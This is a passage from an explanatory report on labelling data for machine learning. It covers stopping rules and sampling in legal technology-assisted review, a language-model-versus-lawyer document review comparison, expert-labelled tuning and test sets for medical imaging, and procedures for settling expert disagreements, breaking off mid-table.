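On the news articles, the model started from 500 correct labels, and further crowd labels barely improved it. A team that labels until the money runs out could therefore waste much of it.

Machnio and colleagues forecast this point by fitting a curve to the early results:

accuracy = ceiling × [1 − (1 − δ)^((B/b + α)^β)]

B is the number of labels bought so far and b is the number per round. The other terms come from the fit. δ sets how much each round adds, α accounts for the first batch, and β controls how quickly the gains fade. In the simplest case, with α = 0 and β = 1, each round closes a fixed share δ of the gap between the current accuracy and the ceiling. With a ceiling of 94%, 20 labels per round and δ = 10%, reaching 85% takes 23 rounds, or 460 labels. Reaching 90% takes 600 labels, and reaching 93% takes 880, almost half as many again.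 If the ceiling is below the target, no number of labels will be enough, and the team should stop or change its method.

The forecasts can be poor. For skin lesions, the fitted curve put the recommended strategy's ceiling at 100%, but the model reached only 75% after using every label in the pool. The curve for another strategy put the ceiling at 54.7%, and the model reached 68.7%. A team could use such a curve to notice that progress is slowing, but should probably keep checking accuracy on a separate test set as labels come in.

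### Reading documents for a lawsuit

In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents that bear on the dispute, and the other side has to find them among what may be hundreds of thousands of emails. Lawyers call the relevant ones responsive. Technology-assisted review is the use of a classifier to decide which documents the lawyers read, and its best-known form is continuous active learning:

1. Lawyers mark a few documents as relevant or not.
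2. A classifier learns from these decisions and ranks all the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. The lawyers read from the top of the ranking and mark each document.
4. The classifier retrains on the new decisions and ranks the remainder again.
5. The lawyers continue until they have a good reason to stop.

Lawyers want to find the relevant documents, so they first read those most likely to be relevant, and the classifier only has to rank these near the top. Medical imaging usually follows the opposite rule because the hospital wants a good model, so it labels the cases that improve the model most, which are often the uncertain ones.

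Lawyers can measure a review's precision by checking what share of the documents they are about to hand over is relevant. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, is harder to measure because nobody knows how many relevant documents remain unread.

A common way to decide when to stop is to track how often the specialist finds a relevant document. If the last 500 documents contained only 5 relevant ones, finding each further one will take at least 100 readings, or more than three hours at two minutes per document. A court may accept stopping at that point. In *Moore v. Publicis*, a 2012 ruling quoted in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, Judge Andrew Peck wrote that a review method should improve recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

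But the lawyers also find fewer relevant documents over time when the classifier ranks a whole group of them too low. Suppose executives discussed a price-fixing deal under the code name "Bluebird", and none of the documents the lawyers read first used it. The classifier may put every Bluebird email near the bottom of the ranking. The lawyers will then see fewer and fewer relevant documents, just as they would if they had found them all.

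### Sampling the unread pile

Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents they have missed by reading a random sample of the unread ones, which is called an elusion test. Suppose a company has 100,000 emails, and its lawyers have read the top 20,000 and found 4,000 relevant ones. They then read 1,000 drawn at random from the other 80,000 and find 5 relevant ones.

- share of unread emails that are relevant: 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%
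- estimated number missed: 0.5% × 80,000 = 400
- estimated recall: 4,000 / (4,000 + 400) = 91%

The estimate is rough because it is based on only five relevant emails. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which means 130 to 930 missed emails and a recall between 81% and 97%. If the sample had contained no relevant emails, the lawyers could be 95% confident that they had missed at most about 240, for a recall of at least 94%.

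When the unread pile is huge, even a low share of relevant documents in the sample can mean that many were missed. If there were a million unread emails instead of 80,000, a sample of 1,000 with no relevant emails would still be compatible with 3,000 missed relevant emails, and recall could be as low as 57%. The lawyers should work out recall before they stop, and may need a much larger sample.

Repeating the test also raises the risk of stopping too early. Suppose recall is still too low, and each sample has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that it is high enough. A team that draws up to ten separate samples during the review and stops at the first good result has a 40% chance of stopping too early (1 − 0.95^10).

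Researchers have proposed many stopping rules. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) distinguishes heuristic rules, which rely on general patterns such as a decline in how often relevant documents turn up, from certification rules, which come with a statistical guarantee. Some rules also change which documents the lawyers read so that the reading supports an estimate. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, improved an existing rule by adding a text classifier's predictions, which needed no extra labels.

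A guarantee usually requires extra reading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that large reviews can recover the cost of a random sample by passing the remaining documents to a cheaper second team. For a single investigator looking for key information, labelling a sample just to decide when to stop may be too much work.

### The early comparisons with manual review

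The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) produced the main evidence against the assumption, once common among lawyers, that reading every document was the safest method. In this series of US government-sponsored experiments, research teams and companies searched the same documents in response to mock legal requests. A senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, defined what counted as relevant for each request. Law students and professional reviewers then judged samples of the documents, and the Topic Authority made the final ruling when teams appealed. This reserved the most expensive person's time for setting the standard and settling contested cases.

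In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) analysed the 2009 results and found that two teams using technology-assisted review did better than the official reviewers would have done by reading the whole collection. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, the two approaches had similar recall, but technology-assisted review had far higher precision. The manual reviewers missed 20% to 75% of the relevant documents. The collection held 569,034 emails, of which about 0.6% were relevant to the median request. Someone reading that many irrelevant emails could easily stop paying attention.

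Nobody read all 569,034 emails, so the study's figures for manual review are projections from the reviewers' first decisions on samples. That is a reasonable way to estimate their accuracy, but the appeals may have biased the estimates. A team has a reason to appeal a reviewer's mistake only when it costs the team points, so the final answers may favour the teams. However, by the study's own classification, relevance was open to argument for only 4% of the missed documents. If that is right, most of the misses were plain errors that a fairer appeals process would also have corrected.

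The comparison also set two successful teams against ordinary reviewers. Grossman and Cormack claimed only that technology-assisted review "can be" better. Two good examples are enough to show that, but not that a typical law firm with typical software would do as well. Durusau (2011), in *The Information Explosion and a Great Article by Grossman and Cormack*, objected that the study showed software making human reviewers more effective and did not debunk human review. This seems right, and it makes the result easier to believe, since people using these systems still read the documents that matter most.

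In later rounds, the answer key limited how well recall could be measured. A blog post by the vendor CloudNine, *TREC Study Finds that Technology Assisted Review is More Cost Effective*, quotes the 2011 overview's description of several teams' recall as "about as high as might reasonably be measured". Once the systems make about as many errors as the answer key contains, a higher score may mean little.

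### Language models against lawyers

Language models can now judge each document from written instructions, without first learning from lawyers' decisions. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of one such tool, Relativity's aiR, with a conventional review in which contract lawyers read documents in the order ranked by an active learning tool. Both reviews covered 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. A subject expert independently judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 responsive. Redgrave reported a recall of 87.7% for the language model and 64.4% for the conventional review.

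Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data. In the sample of 1,000, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | Documents handed over | Responsive | Responsive but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning and contract lawyers | 120 | 47 | 26 |
| Language model alone | 224 | 64 | 9 |

The language model found 17 more responsive documents but handed over 87 more irrelevant ones. Across the whole collection, that would mean handing over about 10,000 documents instead of 5,400. Whether this is a good trade depends on the case, since irrelevant documents take up the other side's time and may reveal confidential matters.

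Cormack and Grossman's main objection is that the two methods had different tasks. In the conventional review, the contract lawyers made the final decisions and rejected about a third of the documents that the expert called responsive, so even a perfect ranking could not have raised recall much above 64%. The language model's recall falls to 59.5% when the lawyers also filter its choices, and the active learning tool's recall rises to 97.2% when every document it put forward counts as found.

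The 97.2% isn't a fair comparison either, because the tool had put forward 34,409 documents, three quarters of the collection, and only about 9% of them were responsive. Cormack and Grossman concede that such a review would probably cost too much. Their stronger evidence compares the methods at equal numbers of documents, where the differences are within the margin of error. A small classifier trained on only 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions roughly matched the language model, and it trained and ran in 8 seconds once the documents were in numerical form.

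They have an interest in this result, because they developed the small classifier's method. On its stricter setting, the language model also agreed with the expert more closely than the contract lawyers or the small classifier did. Its overlap with the expert, meaning the number of documents both marked responsive divided by the number that either did, was 0.42, against 0.32 for the lawyers and 0.36 for the classifier. None of this is decisive, because the sample had only 73 responsive documents and came from a single lawsuit. The opioid cases were also widely reported, so a language model may do worse on a dispute that its training data didn't cover. The evidence suggests that language models can do first-pass review about as well as contract lawyers with older software, but it doesn't yet show that they do it better.

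### Why some of the reading should be random

Cases chosen to help train a model can give a wrong impression of how well it works. If a hospital's model is wrong on 30% of the 200 scans it found most doubtful, it may still be wrong on only 5% of all scans. In litigation, the bias makes the model look better than it is, because many of the top-ranked documents are relevant and reading them doesn't uncover the Bluebird emails at the bottom. Statistical weighting can correct for uneven sampling if every case had some known chance of selection, but it can't correct for cases that the selection rule would never pick. A random sample doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it can turn up the cysts and code names that the model has missed.

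The sample also has to cover the cases that people have already read. In the Redgrave data, the active learning tool showed the contract lawyers about 71 of the 73 documents that the expert judged responsive, and they marked 47 as responsive. An elusion test on the unread documents would have found almost no responsive ones, so the review would have looked nearly complete. The lawyers had read and rejected the other 24, which the expert found because the random sample came from the whole collection.

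## What can a small expert-reviewed subset do for a large cheap dataset?

In the opioid review, the expert judged only 1,000 of the 45,004 documents, about 2%. That was enough to show that the contract lawyers had rejected a third of the relevant documents they read. Many projects plan from the start to buy cheap labels for the whole dataset and have specialists check only a chosen part, an approach known as partial expert review. Usually the cheap labels train the model, and the specialists' labels tune and test it.

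The specialists label the tuning and test sets, where mistakes do the most harm. Developers use the tuning set to choose settings that affect every prediction, and a hospital may use the test results to decide whether to adopt the model.

### Expert labels for tuning

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, used this division for a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The model grades the disease as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Its training set had 1,665,151 photographs. Graders at EyePACS, a US screening network, supplied most of the grades, and ophthalmologists or senior trainees supplied others. The model learned to predict the two kinds of grade separately, so it could use both without treating them as the same.

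Three retina specialists graded another 3,737 photographs for tuning and 1,958 for the final test, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. This took about 17,000 readings plus the discussions. Grading the training set the same way would have taken 5 million readings.

In discussion, the specialists found a lot of disease that they had missed when working alone. In the test set, single specialists caught 74.4% to 82.1% of the 210 images rated moderate or worse by consensus. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, missing 25.

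The final model was also better than an earlier Google model. The table gives the AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease, measured against the specialists' majority vote and against their adjudicated consensus.

| Reference standard | Earlier model | Earlier model with sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

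Krause and colleagues write that adjudicating a subset equal to 0.22% of the training images let them improve the model significantly. But the rise from 0.942 to 0.986 can't be credited to those labels alone, because the team also raised the image resolution from 299 × 299 to 779 × 779 pixels, changed the network's architecture, enlarged the training set and averaged the predictions of ten models. The higher resolution alone accounts for 0.018 of the 0.044 gain. Its benefit is even larger when measured against majority-vote labels, so those labels would also have supported the change.

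The stronger evidence for adjudication comes from mild disease. Its main sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that may fill one pixel or less at the lower resolution and about seven at the higher one. The specialists' majority vote had called 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy, so a model that detected these bulges would often have its correct answers marked wrong. Higher resolution raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades, but by less than 0.01 when measured against the majority vote. A team relying on the majority vote might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

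A direct test would be to tune the same model twice, once on adjudicated grades and once on cheaper ones, and compare the results on one test set. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) reports such an experiment on language tasks, with training labels from automatic sources. When the tuning labels were clean, every method produced a model more accurate than the cheap labels it was trained on. The models barely beat their training labels when the tuning labels came from the same automatic sources, and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

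The tuning set may not need to be large. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022) tests a method that trains only on the cheap labels most likely to be right and uses clean examples to decide what share to keep. Filtering helped about as much with 100 clean examples as with the full tuning sets, which averaged over 2,500. However, overall performance fell with only 100, mostly because the small set was less reliable for choosing which saved version of the model to keep.

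### Should the experts' labels train the model too?

*Weaker Than You Think* also found that, in its experiments, the best methods for learning from cheap labels did no better than a simple model trained directly on the clean tuning set. This raises doubts about the usual practice of training on cheap labels and using the clean ones only for tuning.

How much a small expert-reviewed subset can do probably depends on the model's earlier training. A pretrained language model may need only a few hundred examples to learn a text category, whereas a network learning to find microaneurysms may need many more. Krause and colleagues didn't train a model on the 3,737 adjudicated images alone, and left training with adjudicated grades to future work.

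A project can check this for itself. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) compares three models:

1. one trained on the cheap labels;
2. one trained only on the clean tuning set;
3. one trained on the cheap labels first and then on the clean set.

The cheap labels count as useful if the first or third model does significantly better than the second. The comparison needs no expert labels beyond the tuning and test sets the project already has. The third model is also worth trying for its own sake, since it learns from both kinds of label.

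### Expert labels for testing

Google's chest X-ray study gave the expert-labelled test set a larger role. *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) trained models on 657,954 images to detect four findings: collapsed lungs, fractures, nodules or masses, and opacities (cloudy areas). *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) reports that software extracted labels for over 560,000 images from radiologists' written reports, and that radiologists reviewed about 37,000 images to limit errors.

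Panels of three radiologists reviewed every tuning and test image and settled disagreements by discussion. One test set had 1,818 images from an Indian hospital network, and the other had 1,962 from the public ChestX-ray14 collection.

With these labels, the team could score the models and four other radiologists against the same standard, and the models did about as well as the radiologists. The labels also showed that the hospital network's images were harder than the public ones. The same radiologists caught about 79% of collapsed lungs in the public images but only 52% in the network's. For nodules and masses, the model's AUC was 0.91 on the public images and 0.72 on the network's, so anyone who had tested it only on the public images would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the network's.

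Google then released the adjudicated labels for 4,374 public images, including 2,412 that weren't in the test set. Steiner and Shetty write that the lack of such labels had been a significant barrier to their work. Other teams could test their models against the panel's labels without paying for another panel.

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that still uses the same division. Models had to detect 30 findings in chest X-rays. The 142,928 training images had labels extracted automatically from Spanish reports. Radiologists had reviewed the labels on 1,620 development images, used for tuning, and on 1,400 test images. The best entry had a mean average precision of 0.585. This score measures how near the top a model ranks the images that show each finding, and 1 is perfect.

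Scores on the tuning images can be well above a model's real accuracy when teams make many attempts. During the development phase, 23 teams made 2,475 submissions and saw their scores immediately. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that are all 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. The best of them will score about 95% on average on a tuning set of 100 cases, and still about 91% on a set of 2,000. The organisers therefore ranked the teams on the 1,400 test images, allowing each team at most five submissions and showing no scores along the way.

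### Which question did the experts answer?

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the reference standard affects the choice of model. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the 650 reports without seeing the X-rays. The team then ranked the same models against each set of labels.

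For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the model that ranked first on the report labels ranked 9th on the image labels. For consolidation, fluid or other material filling the air spaces, the model that ranked first on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. The rankings hardly changed for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, which is easier to see. Many of the best models had similar scores, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank. Still, a hospital choosing a model for atelectasis could easily pick a different one depending on which labels it used.

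Fytas and colleagues reject the conclusion that the image labels are right and the report labels only approximate them. The radiologist who wrote the report knew why the patient had come in, which can help tell one cause of a cloudy lung from another. The consultants who saw only the image often disagreed, with a kappa of just 0.15 for atelectasis. The image labels are better for testing what a model can detect in an X-ray, and the report labels for testing whether it matches a diagnosis made with the patient's history.

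A similar problem arises when experts check the cheap labels themselves. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn reports on arm and hand X-rays into training labels. A manual check of the test sets found 98.6% of 61,488 labels correct. This is good evidence that GPT-4o read the reports accurately, but it doesn't show how often the reports differ from what a panel would see in the X-rays.

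### Checking drafts instead of starting from nothing

Experts can label more cases when they check drafted answers instead of writing their own. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a language model extracted labels from reports, and 17 specialist radiologists compared them with the images. They chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", and could add a comment. Three radiologists reviewed each study. Each radiologist could review at most 300 studies, which stopped a few fast readers from dominating the dataset but limited the group to 1,700 studies in total. People tend to accept plausible suggestions, so three radiologists who see the same draft may all overlook the same omission.

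*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed costs for a legal version of this arrangement. It tests whether language models ask for missing facts before they give legal advice. In a preliminary study, 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, were paid $7 an hour. Each read 50 real Chinese civil cases, with two minutes per case, and then wrote from memory what the plaintiff might tell a legal adviser. Two experts with master's degrees in law, paid $15 an hour, reviewed all 800 consultations for the facts that each case depended on.

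For the benchmark itself, a language model wrote 864 consultations and the experts corrected them.

| Work | Hours | Cost | Cost per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates draft 800 consultations | 80 | $560 | $0.70 |
| Experts review those 800 | 30 | $450 | $0.56 |
| Experts correct the 864 written by a model | 24 | $360 | $0.42 |

The first two rows add up to $1,010. If the experts had written the 800 drafts at the students' speed, the drafting alone would have cost $1,200, so the cheaper labour saved only 16%. The study needed non-lawyers anyway, because its purpose was to see what they leave out. Students without legal training included 68.1% of the key facts, compared with 86.6% for the law students.

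Expert review was quick partly because the experts only had to look for two decisive facts, which they had already marked in each case. Correcting the benchmark was harder, since they had to compare each consultation with the court's judgment, add or remove facts, and check for personal details. They spent an average of 100 seconds on each consultation, which seems fast for that much checking. Only one expert corrected each consultation, so the results don't show how many errors a second expert would have found.

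The experts also wrote model consultations and checked the programs that played the client and graded the answers. Altogether they worked 98 hours for $1,470. At the $500 an hour assumed for CUAD, the same hours would have cost $49,000.

### How large should the test set be?

If a model is right on a share p of n randomly drawn test cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), so halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The table gives the margin of error, in percentage points, for three things a hospital might want to know. It assumes that 10% of the cases are diseased and, in the last column, that the two models give different answers on 10% of cases, with one of them right each time.

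| Test cases | Accuracy of 90% | Sensitivity of 90% | Accuracy gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 | ±19 | ±6.2 |
| 400 | ±2.9 | ±9.3 | ±3.1 |
| 2,000 | ±1.3 | ±4.2 | ±1.4 |

With 100 cases, a hospital can tell a good model from a poor one, but not a 90% model from an 87% one. With 400, a two-point gap between models could still be chance. With 2,000, overall accuracy is fairly precise, but sensitivity is measured on only 200 diseased cases. The retinopathy test set had 1,813 gradable images, but the best single specialist's sensitivity of 82.1% was measured on only 210 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points. The true margin is probably wider, because many of the images came from the same patients.

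When a finding is rare, its score can depend on very few images, even in a much larger test set. The CXR-LT organisers also tested models on findings the models had never been trained to recognise, using a set that included 79 images from a second institution. Only 3 of those 79 showed an infarction (dead tissue) and only 1 showed osteopenia (low bone density). The overall score weights the six findings equally, so the one osteopenia image determines a sixth of the score. If a model ranks that image second instead of first, its average precision for osteopenia falls from 1 to 0.5 and its overall score falls by 0.08. Dong and colleagues call this set an initial stress test and warn against treating it as a definitive estimate.

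One remedy is to include extra diseased cases and correct for them afterwards. Suppose a hospital tests every scan that the text software flagged but only one in 50 of the others. It then counts each of the others it tested 50 times. Majkowska and colleagues used this kind of weighting for the hospital network's images. However, a few heavily weighted scans can change the result a lot. The network's confidence intervals were wider than the public set's for all four findings, probably in part because of the weighting.

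These margins don't include errors in the reference standard, such as the disease that the retina specialists' majority vote missed.

### Splitting the expert labels

Developers often spend more expert labels on tuning than on testing.

| Project | Cheaply labelled training images | Expert-labelled tuning images | Expert-labelled test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | 1,665,151 | 3,737 | 1,958 |
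| Dong and colleagues | 142,928 | 1,620 | 1,400 |

A smaller project should probably set the size of its test set first, because the margin of error it needs determines how many cases it must test. Suppose a hospital can afford 2,000 adjudicated scans and wants to measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within 5 percentage points. It needs about 138 diseased patients, which means roughly 1,400 randomly drawn scans if 10% of its patients have the disease. Of the remaining 600, it could use 200 to choose settings and 400 for a final round of training after training on the cheap labels, then use the 200 again to check whether the final round helped.

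## How should disagreements between experts be settled?

The hospital in the last example could afford 2,000 adjudicated scans. The cost of each one depends on how the readers settle their disagreements, and a scan can take from two to nine readings.

### What each procedure costs

When three experts decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, the third is needed only if the first two disagree, because a third opinion can't overturn two that agree. Asking the third expert only in those cases gives the same answers with fewer readings. If each expert is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on 18% of cases, and 1,000 cases take 2,180 readings instead of 3,000.

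Many projects choose a senior specialist as the third reader, so the most expensive person reads only the 180 disputed cases. If the specialist is right on 95% of them, the final labels are 98.1% accurate, compared with 97.2% if the third reader is no better than the first two. The gain in practice may be smaller, because disputed cases are usually harder than average.

When three experts grade on a scale, they can give three different grades, which leaves no majority. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* used a majority vote of three ophthalmologists and discarded any eye that got three different grades. This removes some of the hardest eyes, so the test is probably easier than clinical practice. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* added a third grader when two disagreed and took the median grade, which exists even when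 all three differ. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, an Egyptian survey, required three graders to be unanimous and had a consultant with at least 14 years of experience decide the other cases.

Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, tested how consistently three procedures graded photographs of 129 eyes by running each procedure twice. The procedures were a single reader, a majority vote, and two readers with a senior adjudicator. All the readers had more than ten years of experience and used a 12-step scale. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was above 0.8 for all three procedures. The majority vote scored highest but left 11% of eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other two, so Domalpally and colleagues recommend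 the senior adjudicator. Their results also suggest that experienced readers with a detailed scale can be fairly consistent alone, though their grades may still be wrong.

Discussion, unlike voting, lets readers change their minds. In a live discussion, one reader can point to a spot that the others overlooked, which is how the specialists working with Krause and colleagues found disease that their majority vote had missed. But live meetings are hard to schedule, and a confident or senior person can sway the others. Readers avoid both problems when they discuss cases online in rounds, taking turns and seeing each other's labels and comments but not names.

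| Procedure | Readings per case |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 3 |
| Two readers, and a third if they differ | 2 or 3 |
| Three readers, and a senior one unless all agree | 3 or 4 |
| Three readers, then a live discussion of disputed cases | 3, plus the meeting |
| Three readers, then up to two anonymous rounds | 3 to 9 |

### Two panels read the same X-rays

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared voting with anonymous discussion on 1,100 chest X-rays, one per patient, from five Indian hospitals. About 500 of the images probably showed an abnormality, a much higher share than in ordinary practice. Nine US-certified radiologists formed two separate groups, and three readers drawn at random from each group read each image. They looked for six findings, including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid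 in the lungs) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

After the three readers on each panel had read the images alone, they discussed their disagreements for up to two rounds. In each round, they took turns, in random order, relabeling the image and leaving comments. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. The two panels never communicated with each other.

No CT scans were available to show who was right, so Duggan and colleagues measured whether two panels using the same method reached the same answers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two single readers, one from each group, and between the two panels. Under "Any reader", a panel reported a finding if at least one of its three members had marked it.

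| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Voting improved agreement on every finding. Discussion then improved it a lot for fractures and edema but made little difference for most other findings, and agreement on nodules fell slightly. Even where alpha was only about 0.3, the readers gave the same answer on more than 70% of images, because each finding was absent from most images.

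Within the panels, 88% of disagreements ended within two rounds, and agreement between the panels changed most after the first round. The first panel discussed its unresolved cases for up to three more rounds, but few labels changed. A project can therefore stop after one or two rounds without losing much.

But agreement within a panel does not guarantee agreement between panels. On one X-ray, readers within each panel disagreed about whether there was a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. After discussion, one panel decided there was and the other decided there wasn't. The second panel also ended up marking 25 to 66 more images as positive for each finding except fractures. Readers who settle many cases together may develop their own standard. A project with only one panel can't detect this, so it may be worth asking outside readers to settle a sample of the same disputes.

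### Matching the remedy to the cause

Duggan and colleagues traced the disagreements to three causes: a reader missed something, readers applied different thresholds, or they gave the same abnormality different names.

Disagreements about fractures came mostly from readers missing them. A subtle rib fracture is easy to overlook but easy to confirm once pointed out. In the first panel, every disputed fracture was eventually marked as present, so counting any reader's report as a finding worked as well as discussion, and it took three readings per image instead of up to nine. This rule suits findings that readers rarely report by mistake. If each of three readers wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, and their errors are independent, the rule flags 14% of healthy scans. For airspace opacity, agreement under this rule was no better than agreement between single readers.

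Disagreements about edema and cardiomegaly were mostly about thresholds. Two radiologists can see the same faint haze and disagree about whether it is enough to count as edema. Adding more readers doesn't settle where the threshold should be, so Duggan and colleagues recommend clear written thresholds, followed by discussion. On one image, a reader who had been outvoted on cardiomegaly convinced the other two by measuring the width of the heart relative to the chest. Edema has no comparable measurement. The team had already told readers to mark only moderate or worse edema, because readers in the early data often disagreed between "mild" and "none", but agreement was still only 0.44 after discussion.

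With airspace opacity, readers could usually see that something was there but disagreed about what it was. In the first panel, readers disagreed only about opacity versus edema on 51 images. After discussion, the panel labeled 20 of them opacity, 11 edema, 15 both and 5 neither. Duggan and colleagues think a majority vote may be enough for such disputes, but that some need another kind of scan. Three radiologists can't settle by discussion whether they are seeing infection or fluid if the X-ray doesn't show the difference.

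All three causes applied to nodules, which are small round spots in the lung. The scoring also caused part of the fall in agreement after discussion. Readers could answer "Hedge" when unsure, and the second panel often chose it over "Absent". The analysis counted "Hedge" as "Present", so doubts about faint spots counted as positive findings.

### Using written criteria to shorten the argument

With a feature-based rubric, readers assess each sign of a disease separately, so they can see where they differ. If they grade only overall severity, a dispute between "moderate" and "severe" doesn't show which signs they disagree about.

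Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested this with five panels of three retina specialists, who all graded the same 499 photographs. One panel settled disagreements in person. Two did so remotely in turns, grading severity alone, and two worked remotely with a feature-based rubric. Google's summary of the study gives these weighted kappas for agreement with the in-person panel:

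- remote, severity alone: 0.948 and 0.943
- remote, with the rubric: 0.921 and 0.963

The remote panels reached nearly the same grades as the panel that met in person. The rubric made no clear difference to agreement, but it reduced the number of rounds panels needed to reach consensus. The study counted rounds, not minutes, so filling in the extra features may have used up some of the time saved.

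Discussing some cases can also improve the labels on others. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical trials and at first often disagreed about how the summaries described patients, treatments and outcomes. Clearer instructions helped, but disagreements about patients and outcomes remained. The evaluators then discussed their worst disagreements and agreed on how to rate them. When they independently rated 15 new documents afterwards, they agreed more closely than they had on the full set of 75. The sample is small, and practice may account for some of the gain, but the discussion seems to have taught the evaluators rules they could reuse, which is a good reason to hold it early in a project.

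Some disagreements don't need discussion. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled every dispute between two readers and sorted nearly all of them into five types: different wording for the same answer, different amounts of detail, a slip by one reader that wouldn't affect treatment, ambiguity in the question or the patient's record, and substantive conflict. Only the last type could change how doctors managed the patient. A project short of senior time could have a junior person filter out the differences in wording and detail first.

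*ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) sent only serious disagreements to a panel. The dataset tests whether software can find good contract clauses for a lawyer to reuse. One student and two experienced attorneys used a four-page rubric to rate how well each clause answered a query, such as "mutual liability cap", from one to five stars. Three or more stars meant that the clause was relevant. A panel of three to six attorneys reviewed the ratings only if they were more than two stars apart or the raters disagreed about relevance.

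Ratings of 5, 5 and 3 would therefore stand, since all three raters found the clause relevant and the gap was only two stars. Ratings of 4, 3 and 2 would go to the panel, because one rater thought the clause irrelevant. The panel adjusted the ratings only until they were within two stars of one another, and the final score was the average of the three. This preserves small differences of opinion, because the panel only has to resolve large ones.

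The disagreement rate was 21%. If that share of the pairs went to the panel, every 100 pairs would take 300 first ratings and another 63 to 126 readings by panel members. The attorneys worked for free, but Wang and colleagues value an attorney's hour at $550, so panels of this size would be expensive for anyone paying. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the attorneys' experience and industries. They also argue that the order of the clauses is more certain than their exact scores, and the order is what a search tool has to get right.

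### Errors that nobody disputes

When a procedure calls in extra readers only after a disagreement, nobody rechecks a mistake that the first readers share. Bary and colleagues' flexible rule has the same weakness.

Suppose two readers answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 cases, and each reader gets 100 wrong. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where both are wrong on the same 50.

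| | Independent errors | Wrong together on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent for review | 180 | 100 |
| Shared mistakes left unseen | 10 | 50 |
| Agreement between the readers | 82% | 90% |

When the readers share more errors, 5% of the final labels are wrong instead of 1%, even if the reviewer settles every disputed case correctly. Yet the project looks better, because the readers agree more often and the review costs less.

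A Thai eye-screening study shows how much the way disagreements are settled can affect published results. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared a Google algorithm with the 13 people who graded photographs for the national screening programme, using 25,326 gradable images. If the algorithm and the regional grader disagreed on an image, and at least one of the two saw moderate or worse disease, retina specialists reviewed it. When the two agreed, their shared grade became the reference standard.

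For the disputed images, two specialists first graded alone, then took turns revising their grades while seeing each other's grades and comments. If they still disagreed after three gradings each, a senior specialist decided. To save time, nobody settled disputes between no disease and mild disease, because neither grade would lead to a referral.

The team also had the specialists review about 1,250 images, a random 5% of those on which the grader and the algorithm agreed. The specialists accepted the shared answer on moderate or worse disease 96.2% of the time. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then estimated what the scores would have been if the specialists had reviewed every image.

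| | Mostly disputed images reviewed | Estimate for a full review |
|---|---|---|
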